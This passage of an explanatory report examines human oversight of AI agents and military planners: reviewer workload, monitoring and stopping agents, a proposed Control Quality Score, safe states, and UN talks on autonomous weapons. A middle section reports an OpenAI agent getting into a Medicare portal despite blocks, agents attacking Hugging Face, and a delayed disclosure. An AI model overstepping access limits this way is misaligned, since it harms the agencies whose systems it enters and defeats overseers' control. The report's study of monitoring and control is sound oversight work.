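The simplest remedy is to send reviewers fewer proposals. If the planner in the example showed only its best 100 instead of all 300, the two reviewers would have almost ten minutes for each. Some evidence from hospitals supports this. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that primary-care clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The study was observational, so something else about busy visits may explain part of the drop. In a headquarters, fewer proposals can also mean fewer strikes, so the decision belongs to the commander who sets the number of targets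 for the first day. Reviewing fewer proposals would not necessarily have spared the school, which was near the top of the list.

A second review of each proposal is worth adding mainly when the organisation can pay for the extra hours. Without them, two reviewers who both examine all 300 proposals have 1.6 minutes for each, instead of the 3.2 they have when they split the proposals between them. If each then catches 40 per cent of errors independently, together they catch 64 per cent (1 − 0.6²), hardly better than the 60 per cent they caught when they split the proposals. If the shorter time cuts each reviewer's rate below about 37 per cent, they catch fewer errors than they would by dividing the work.

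The reviewers also have to work independently, which is hard to arrange. In an Australian children's hospital, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed that nurses nearly always double-checked medicines as required, but more than 90 per cent of the time the second nurse already knew the first one's answer. Errors were no less common with these checks than when a single nurse did the work. A second targeting officer should therefore not see the first one's verdict, and should preferably start from a different source.

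Software can provide another check. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir updated Maven after Minab to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies. Stanley wants people and machines to check each other in this way. But a program that searches only the main database would have missed the analyst's 2019 note, and staff who expect the program to find mistakes may check less carefully.

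Showing reviewers the planner's reasons helps less than people expect. In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A fluent paragraph from a language model could easily have the same effect. In a 2023 study using maze puzzles, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced excessive reliance when they made a hard answer much easier to check. So the screen should show what the reviewer needs to test the proposal, such as the date of the latest image and the name of the person who last confirmed what the building was. Offering alternatives can also help, provided that the reviewer can choose "none of these". But alternatives don't answer Davidovic's objection that reviewers cannot consider evidence the agent never showed them.

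Organisations can also plant errors in the plans they send for approval. Airport security software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, partly because people overlook things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching simulated bags missed 7 per cent of the target objects when half the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Planting errors means reviewers see them more often, and it lets the organisation measure the share they catch, which it would otherwise have to guess.

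One shift is too short to estimate reliably what share of planted errors reviewers catch. If they catch 9 of 15 in one shift, their true rate could be anywhere from about 32 to 84 per cent. After ten shifts with the same result, the range narrows to about 52 to 68 per cent. The software must remove every planted proposal before anyone can act on it, and for target lists a separate program should confirm the removal. The unit should use the results to adjust the workload, not to punish reviewers, because those who expect punishment for missing a planted error may start refusing everything.

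Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice is the most direct way to counter automation bias. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar methods with 199 people in 2021. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. The results for professionals are more mixed. When Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to record a provisional answer first, they became less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. People defend an answer once they have given it. Lower agreement with the AI is acceptable when reviewing a strike, because wrongly approving one kills people, while wrongly refusing one usually just causes a delay. It is harder to justify in an emergency department where the AI is usually right and delay can kill.

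Reviewers with three minutes cannot work out a whole plan for themselves before seeing the system's, but they can answer one question independently. An officer shown only a recent satellite image of the site in Minab, without its label, and asked to write down what the building was might well have written "school". A pharmacist could likewise write down a safe dose range before seeing the planner's figure. For serious and irreversible decisions, getting such an answer first is probably the best use of a short review because it supplies independent information. In a planned campaign, there is time to do this before the first day.

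Bode's own proposals deal with what happens after someone has a doubt. She argues that people and AI systems influence each other, so an organisation cannot secure judgment just by placing a person at the end of the process. The people who use a system should be able to check its outputs against other sources, challenge them, and communicate with those who built it and supply its data. Bode also wants consistent records that carry concerns up and down the chain of command. With these measures, Central Command's staff might have learned that Maven was not guaranteed to detect stale intelligence. The analyst who saw the school in 2019 needed a way to tell the people choosing targets, and a note in a disconnected system could not reach them.

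## Monitoring, stopping and investigating an agent

After a reviewer approves a plan, a road may close or a patient may get worse, and the agent may change the plan while carrying it out. Someone therefore has to watch the agent at work. Three of the ten Pentagon officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would do this continuously for their project.

### What to watch

An organisation needs to know whether the agent is staying within its authority, whether its picture of the situation is right, and whether people could still stop it.

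A program can check whether an agent stayed within its authority by comparing every logged action with the agent's written permissions. Limits enforced while the agent runs will block many forbidden actions, but the blocked attempts are also useful evidence. An agent that keeps requesting data it is not allowed to have may eventually find another way to get it, so repeated denied requests should trigger an alarm.

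Checking the agent's picture of the situation requires data that the agent does not use. If the distribution company's agent lists switch Q as open, the engineer can compare that record with a separate voltage reading or telephone the repair crew.

People can lose the ability to intervene even when the agent is working properly. The engineer may be dealing with another alarm, or the link to the substation may have failed. The company can test for this during ordinary work by sending the agent a harmless correction, such as a request for more frequent reports, and timing how long the agent takes to comply.

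### The cost of a slow reaction

Suppose an agent acts every two seconds and starts to rely on a false reading. The monitor takes 20 seconds to raise an alarm. The operator needs 45 seconds to notice and understand the alarm and another 20 to decide what to do. The stop command takes effect 5 seconds later. In those 90 seconds the agent completes 45 actions.

Faster operators help only a little. If training cuts the operator's part from 65 seconds to 45, the agent still completes 35 actions. Slowing the agent to one action every 30 seconds would cut the number to three.

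Some tasks need this speed, however, and for these *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible). When the running total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause and ask for new authorisation. If each action scores 0.1 and the limit is 2, the agent pauses after 20 actions, or 40 seconds, before the operator has reacted. With a limit of 5, it would complete all 45 actions without pausing.

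### The Control Quality Score

The budget belongs to a larger scheme for military agents, which Subramanyam Sahoo proposed in a workshop paper in March 2026. The premise is that human control can weaken gradually during a mission, so commanders should measure it continuously and restrict the agents as it falls. The Control Quality Score (CQS) uses six components, each scaled from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control), and takes the lowest:

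CQS = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

The readings in this example are invented. They concern five agents that route supply trucks.

| Component | Invented reading | Score | Alert if below |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*₁: match between what operators meant and how the agents interpreted it | Average difference of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| *n*₂: effect of corrections | An officer orders ten trucks off a road and seven leave it | 0.70 | 0.6 |
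| *n*₃: agreement about the facts | The agents give a 90 per cent chance that a bridge is open; the officer gives 40 per cent | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| *n*₄: irreversibility budget remaining | The agents have used 1.5 out of 5 | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| *n*₅: time since an operator last confirmed the agents' state | 6 minutes, out of a maximum of 30 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| *n*₆: share of agents that respond and follow their orders | Five out of five | 1.00 | 0.7 |

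The CQS is 0.50, because of the disagreement about the bridge. Sahoo's thresholds determine the response:

- above 0.8, the mission continues with routine monitoring;
- from 0.6 to 0.8, commanders check more often and send small test corrections;
- from 0.4 to 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions and may not use any more of their budget;
- from 0.2 to 0.4, they may only protect themselves and hold position, and need authorisation for each action;
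- below 0.2, they go into a predefined safe state.

The truck agents could therefore take only reversible actions until someone had found out whether the bridge was open.

Taking the lowest score stops five good components from hiding a bad one. An average would have given 0.76 and led only to extra checks. But the minimum doesn't show how many components are failing. If the score for corrections also fell to 0.50, the CQS would stay the same. When two components get worse together, the minimum reflects only the worse of the two, although Sahoo argues that it reflects their combined effect. Commanders need to see all six scores, which the proposed dashboard would show.

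Some components are much easier to measure than others. Measuring the time since the last confirmation requires only a clock, and measuring the budget requires a list of scored actions. The first component requires a numerical distance between two meanings, which Sahoo does not define. Testers could estimate it before deployment, but nobody writes down the exact intended meaning of every order during a battle. The effect of a correction is easy to measure when the correction changes a number of trucks, but it is hard to define 70 per cent compliance with "be more careful near the village".

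The third component also measures disagreement rather than error. According to the officials' account of the Minab strike, Maven and the staff who relied on it had the same outdated classification of the school, so this score could have been close to 1.

The thresholds also fit together poorly. The rules freeze the rest of an agent's irreversibility budget once it has used just over 40 per cent, when *n*₄ drops below 0.6, but the alert for that component comes only when the agent has used more than 70 per cent.

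Sahoo reports no test of the scheme in use, but works through an imaginary mission in which eight surveillance drones receive false sensor data. One drone makes only 40 per cent of the change its commander ordered, which Sahoo converts to a score of 0.67. This implies that 60 per cent counts as full compliance, but elsewhere in the mission the standard is 100 per cent. Under that standard the CQS would have been 0.40 instead of 0.58, at the boundary of a stricter level of response.

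Sahoo accepts that the components need calibration and that the scheme could overload operators. An enemy could also feed the agents false data to lower the score and force them to stop. One suggested defence is to vary the thresholds randomly, but that would make it harder for commanders to predict when their agents will stop. For now, a headquarters would do better to treat the components as separate alarms, starting with the clock and the budget, and keep the combined score for exercises.

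### When stopping does harm

Sahoo's examples of a safe state are returning to base, holding position and powering down. These may suit a surveillance drone over open country, but a patient can die within minutes if a ventilator powers down. In general, a safe state is one the system can reach quickly and that keeps people from serious harm until someone takes over.

| Setting | If everything stops | Safe state | What people need to take over |
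|---|---|---|---|
| An agent adjusts a ventilator | A patient who cannot breathe unaided may die | The agent loses control, and the ventilator sounds an alarm and continues on the last settings a clinician approved | Staff trained to set it, a hand-operated breathing bag at the bedside and a spare ventilator |
| An agent switches power lines | Customers may lose supply, and a half-finished switching plan may endanger a crew | The agent can send no commands, switches stay where they are, and conventional protection and balancing controls keep running | Engineers with a current network diagram, crews who can operate switches by hand, and radios that work in a blackout |
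| An agent coordinates a military operation | Units may lose supplies, warnings or cover while in contact with the enemy | No new strikes begin, units follow their last confirmed orders, and missile defences stay on | Officers who know the plan, printed maps and orders, and a separate radio network |

The ventilator's safe state depends on keeping the agent separate from the program that pumps the air, because if one program did both jobs, stopping the agent would also stop the patient's air supply.

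Safe states can also expire. Suppose the distribution company's agent stops at noon, after closing switch T. The switches can stay as they are until the evening, when demand on section 3 would overload substation B. An engineer has to reduce the substation's load before then, so the alarm should show how long the safe state will last.

The right safe state may also change during an operation. Drones covering a river crossing can return to base before the troops set out, but if they leave halfway through, the troops lose their cover. Planners therefore have to decide, preferably while writing the plan, what the agent should do at each stage if someone stops it.

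### Manual fallback

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, which restored supply within about six hours. They could do this because the breakers had hand controls and the crews knew how to use them. The attackers had also damaged equipment that connected the control rooms to the substations, and more than two months later the companies still did not have full remote control. AI played no part in the incident, but a utility that had to shut down a faulty agent could also have to operate its equipment by hand.

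Suppose a utility has 40 substations and each visit takes 45 minutes, including the drive. Twenty crews could visit them all in an hour and a half, but five would need six hours. If the utility cuts its crews from twenty to five because an agent now does the switching, it saves on wages every day but makes this kind of blackout four times as long.

Staff also need practice working without AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before they had the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of examinations. A few months after its introduction, they found them in only 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the drop.

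People who rely on automation may lose more of their planning skill than their manual skill. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation reduced. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Allocating beds or planning a switching sequence is closer to those mental tasks. A hospital could run a normal shift without its AI planner once a month and record how long the work takes and what goes wrong. The drill should also use the spare equipment, so that staff find problems such as flat radio batteries before a blackout.

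### The Medicare portal

An organisation can use its fallback only after it notices that something is wrong. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about cybersecurity incidents in which its agents took unintended actions, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In one, an internal agent was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

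Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
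| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the access when it happened. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal's blocks had been "telling the AI agent, 'no'". An alarm triggered by refused requests, at either OpenAI or the government, might have alerted someone the same day.

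OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old records after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. By October this wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data and was costing more than $500,000 a day. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in unintended ways. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to warn New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. One fast warning from a company already under scrutiny is limited evidence, but live monitoring clearly gives people a chance to act that they would not have if a review found the breach two months later.

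Detection accounts for only part of the delay. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the incident before it told anyone in Australia. It then emailed an address for public tip-offs, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information."

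Early information can be wrong. In September the deputy prime minister described the agent's contact with three other government websites as normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. To allow for such errors, a first notice can separate what the sender has confirmed from what it suspects, and give a date for the next update. It should go to a named person who answers the phone at night as well as to an inbox. The recipient also needs a procedure for handling it. In 2024, auditors judged Services Australia's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

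A legal deadline would give the company less discretion over when to report. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). A 15-day rule in Australia, counted from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to send its notice by 27 August, two weeks before it did.

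Australia may get such a rule. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But the published text asks officials only to consider reporting deadlines and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Until there is a law, a hospital or utility has to put the deadline in its contract, and should count the days from when the supplier first suspects a problem, not from when the supplier finishes its inquiry.

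### Setting up an investigation

Investigators need records that let them reconstruct both the agent's actions and the choices people had at the time:

- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and permissions in use;
- the data the agent received, with their source and time;
- every action, including attempts that other systems refused;
- what each reviewer saw, how long they had, and what they decided;
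- each alarm, each attempt to intervene, and the time it took to work.

The agent must not be able to change or delete these records. Investigators should also check the agent's written account of its reasons against the log.

The organisation that ran the agent will usually have to secure the records, but it should not be the only one to examine them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a 37-page report and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). Outside review provides a check on the company, but a weaker one if the company decides what the reviewers may see. A regulator with the power to demand records would depend less on the company's cooperation.

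Sahoo proposes that a national regulator carry out or oversee a compulsory review whenever the CQS falls below 0.6. Reviewers would reconstruct the events, find the causes, determine who was accountable and update the rules. However, people may hide their mistakes from a review that also assigns blame. International aviation rules therefore separate safety investigations from proceedings about blame, and hospitals and armed forces could do the same.

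Military secrecy makes outside review harder. Under Sahoo's proposal, technical details could stay classified, but civilian overseers would learn that an incident had happened, who was accountable and what had changed as a result. Legislators asking about Minab have been unable to get even this information from the Pentagon.

### Who is responsible

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can foresee everything it will do, and punishing the machine would be pointless. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that using them would be unethical because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they caused.

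The argument is strongest if we look only at the moment of the accident. Suppose the distribution company's agent closes T too early and injures a member of the repair crew. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that particular error. But the company could foresee that the agent would sometimes make errors, and it still chose to let the agent switch, decided how many engineers would watch it, and did or did not install an interlock. Organisations can assign duties for these earlier choices before anything goes wrong:

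| Who | Duty to assign in advance | What investigators should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Operator on shift | Watch the agent and stop it when necessary | Did the alarm and the stop command work, and was there time to use them? |
| Commander, clinician or control engineer | Decide when to use the agent and within what limits | Did the limits suit the conditions that day? |
| Institution | Provide testing, staff, training and manual fallback | Could one person watch as many agents as the institution assigned? |
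| Supplier | Build the agent as described, disclose faults and give prompt notice | What did the supplier know, and when did it tell the customer? |

More than one of them may have failed, so finding a fault in one row should not end the inquiry.

The Australian review suggests using criminal law in a similar way. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new "failure to prevent" offence would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors would presumably not have to show that anyone intended the harm.

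Assigning duties does not completely close the gap. An institution can give an operator the duty to stop an agent without giving them enough time or a working control, and then blame them for a decision the institution made. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Institutions should therefore assign a duty only to someone who has the means to carry it out.

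The agent may also injure a worker even when everyone has done their duty. There may be nobody to blame, but the company can still owe the worker compensation, as many employers already do for workplace accidents that were nobody's fault.

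## Agreements between states

A headquarters can tighten its own approval procedure within weeks, but it cannot change its enemy's. States that want common limits must first agree on what those limits cover. An agreement might cover only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, or it might also cover AI planners that rank targets and sequence attacks for a person to order. As far as is publicly known, people ordered the strikes that US forces planned with Maven in Iran, so an agreement on autonomous weapons alone would not have covered most of them.

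| Instrument | Does it cover a planner that only proposes? | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law of armed conflict | Yes, through the duties of the people who use the planner | Yes |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | No, unless the planner is part of a system that can attack by itself | No |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Yes | No |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Yes | No |
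| Documents of the REAIM summits on military AI, 2023 to 2026 | Yes | No |
| Statements on human control of nuclear weapons | Some do | No |
| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | It sets no limits on any planner | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | No, because it leaves out national defence | Yes, once in force, for states that ratify it |

The only binding instrument in the table that covers military planners is the law that existed before them.

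### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed whether lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) need a protocol too.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), a working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and other technology that work together and, once in use, can find, choose and attack a target with no operator stepping in. A comparison by Sari (2026) shows that other definitions, including the one in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, are also based on selecting and engaging targets.

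The experts adopted a revised text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", which the people planning the attack must have determined themselves. Much as under the US directive, a particular formation counts as such a group, but a class of target does not.

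It is legally sensible to draw the line between targets that an operator preselects and targets that the weapon chooses. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that attackers can complete their duty to verify a target before launch if an operator has preselected it. They can hardly verify a particular tank that the weapon will choose later.

The staff officer's planner has no weapons, so it falls outside the definition. But the headquarters could connect it to armed drones and add a setting that requires approval for each attack. If an administrator can switch that setting off, the combined system could arguably attack by itself, and a promise to leave the setting on may not change that.

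Like the directive, the exception for preselected targets sets no minimum time for the decision. The chair's explanation does not make clear whether an officer who accepts the planner's choice of formation after ten seconds has "determined" the group. If acceptance is enough, the definition of autonomous weapons covers neither the drones nor the software that effectively chose their targets.

### The wording on human judgment and control

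Under the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. The measures for achieving this include:

- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- preventing the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- ensuring that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can neutralise itself;
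- having a person assess the legal obligations.

Much of this changed in September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the chair explaining why he had removed a paragraph. The corresponding passage in the December draft told states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations had rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties.

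He also changed a requirement that people understand the weapon's effects to a requirement that the effects be understandable. A commander who does not understand the effects might still satisfy the second version.

France later said the text was missing several elements, including limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. That gap would matter for weapons controlled by AI agents, since agents revise their plans as they go. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

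By September, delegates were using the phrase "control and human judgment". If the adopted text keeps that word order, "human" may apply only to "judgment", and a government could argue that software is allowed to exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control of a weapon.

### What states wanted, and what they agreed

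Statements at a preparatory meeting that month, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, show how far apart the governments remained despite the consensus:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, South Africa | Begin negotiating now; more discussion alone will achieve little |
| Switzerland | Aim for a binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
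| United States | Allow several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, and exchange national practice voluntarily |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| China | Develop rules within the convention, under a mandate everyone can accept |
| India | Continue deliberating, and avoid stigmatising new technology |

By September, 76 states had backed negotiations on new rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, or about 55 per cent of its members. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision that the other 127 support.

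The parties held a review conference from 16 November until after four in the morning on 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that Russian procedural objections had already caused some formal sessions to be cancelled.

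The result was a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the experts will also recommend what legal status it should have. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said the parties would decide at the end of the process whether to make it binding, non-binding or a mixture.

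This goes further than the previous mandate, under which the experts only had to formulate possible elements of an instrument. But it is well short of the binding instrument that the UN secretary-general asked states in 2023 to conclude by 2026, and any party can still block the result in 2028.

Some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate outside the convention. States did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without waiting for every military power to agree. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and since 2025 five European states that feel threatened by Russia have left the mine ban. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. An outside treaty could contain stronger rules, but the states that joined would probably be those that least need them.

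### Military AI beyond weapons

Other diplomatic efforts do cover AI planning systems. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. A second resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026.

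Ingvild Bode, who warned about nominal human control in those exchanges, used decision-support systems as her main example. She noted that the measures on human control in the weapons draft appear designed to keep it from becoming nominal. She also sees an emerging idea that people must have enough capacity to act on their own judgment if their side is to comply with the law of armed conflict. This is one expert's interpretation, and the exchanges did not commit anyone to it. But the idea would apply to the officer with ten seconds per target, whose situation is largely left out of the weapons talks.

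The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced increasingly detailed documents, but support for them has shrunk. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first document in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the document, and both the United States and China declined. The 2026 document's principles include human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing.

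The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It expressly covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to train staff to guard against automation bias, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A headquarters that followed the declaration would give its AI planning system more attention from senior officials than Directive 3000.09 requires. The declaration's standing is now uncertain because the United States has since declined to endorse similar principles in A Coruña.

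### Nuclear weapons

Rival states have come closest to agreement on the narrowest subject, human control of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on how to verify this.

The US-China statement concerns the final decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment, to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Suppose software detects an apparent attack, discards one possible response and gives a president the other three. If the president chooses freely among them, the decision complies with the US-China statement. Under the 2022 commitment, people would also have to be involved in assessing the attack and preparing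 the options, if those steps count as critical.

In 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control in 2025, with the United States and Russia among those voting against. A vote against the resolution is weak evidence that a government plans to automate a launch, since the government may object to the UN's wording or involvement. The votes do show that governments prefer commitments they have written themselves, even on nuclear weapons.

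States can agree more easily on human control over nuclear weapons than over AI systems that plan conventional operations, because few people can order a nuclear strike and neither side gains from an accidental war. Conventional planning systems are much more numerous, and armed forces expect an advantage from using them.

### Hospitals, power and water

International law already forbids many attacks on hospitals and civilian infrastructure, however they are planned, but states have not agreed on a rule specifically for attacks planned by AI. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilian hospitals. A hospital can lose this protection only if someone uses it to harm the enemy, and normally only after a warning is ignored. Additional Protocol I forbids the states bound by it from attacking drinking-water installations to deprive civilians of them. It also gives special protection to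 dams and nuclear power stations.

An ordinary power station that supplies a military base may become a lawful target, subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions. An AI planner that scores only the loss to the base will make the station look like a good target, because the score omits the harm to any hospital on the same power line.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates why with the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries them, but it could be back in civilian use by the time a weapon finds it. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but the July 2026 draft did not. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons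 that target people, partly because it doubts that such weapons could reliably spare wounded or surrendering soldiers.

The proposed limit would protect the power station from an autonomous weapon even while the station supplied the base. It would not stop a planner from proposing the station as a target to a commander, who could then send a piloted aircraft. To close this gap, governments could agree that every targeting planner must block the locations of hospitals and essential water and power plants unless a named officer lifts the block for one site. Each site would need only a line or two in the software, like the dispatcher's rule for ambulance C. Keeping the list current would be harder, as the outdated entry for the school in Minab shows.

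Since 2015, UN members have accepted a non-binding norm against cyber operations that intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure in violation of international law. The norm does not distinguish between human attackers and AI agents.

### Checking a promise about software

Under the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, inspectors could count missiles, and satellites could monitor the sites between visits. An AI planning system gives inspectors little to count. If a state promised that its system would wait for approval before sending any attack order, an inspector might confirm the setting, but an administrator could change it a minute later with no outward sign.

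Inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, a short code calculated from it that changes if anyone alters a single character. This would reveal changes to the copy they were shown, but it would not prove that the headquarters was running that copy. Harmless updates would also change the fingerprint. Elbaum and Panter's war games showed that rewriting a language-model planner's instructions can change its behaviour a great deal, even if the model stays the same.

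Governments are also unwilling to let others inspect their systems. Türkiye stated that nothing in the experts' report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, and few armed forces would let an enemy study how their planning system chooses targets. Several measures avoid this problem because they don't require access to the code.

An incident channel lets one government warn another that an AI system has malfunctioned. A precedent is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on procedures for dangerous encounters between their navies, whose officers met regularly to discuss violations. If one government reported a faulty AI planner and promised to turn back the drones it directed, the other could not inspect the planner but could see whether the drones turned back.

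The United States and China announced a similar arrangement after President Trump met President Xi in September 2026. Washington described an AI-incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, with a further exchange due by November. These arrangements give the two governments a way to talk but don't limit what either may delegate to an AI military planner. A channel also works only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

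Shared test methods require more openness from states. According to UNODA, the UN disarmament office, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) ran four workshops during the experts' August session, in which delegates worked through realistic combat scenarios and the legal questions they raised. States could go further by agreeing on a test method, running it on their own planning systems and publishing the results. The United States and India suggested voluntary exchanges of national practice. Outsiders could not confirm that a government had tested the version it uses, but governments without a test method would at least gain one.

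Declared approval procedures are easier to compare with events. Suppose a headquarters declares that ten officers approve strikes, that each works eight hours a day, and that every approval takes at least 30 minutes. It can approve at most 160 strikes a day. If its enemy counts 340 strikes in a day, either the declaration is false or the headquarters has added staff. The enemy can notice this discrepancy without access to the AI planning system. A count below 160 proves little, because the officers might be approving each strike in ten seconds while a shortage of aircraft keeps the number of strikes down.

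A neutral body could also examine approval records after a war. If officers had skipped the procedure in 5 per cent of cases, a random sample of 60 records would include at least one such case about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The state would have to keep complete records and let the body choose the sample, so these inspections are more plausible between allies than between enemies.

### A treaty or national rules

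The case for a treaty is partly about competition. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to require human approval for strikes, and score the results like this:

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| We keep approval | 3 for us, 3 for them | 1 for us, 4 for them |
| We drop approval | 4 for us, 1 for them | 2 for us, 2 for them |

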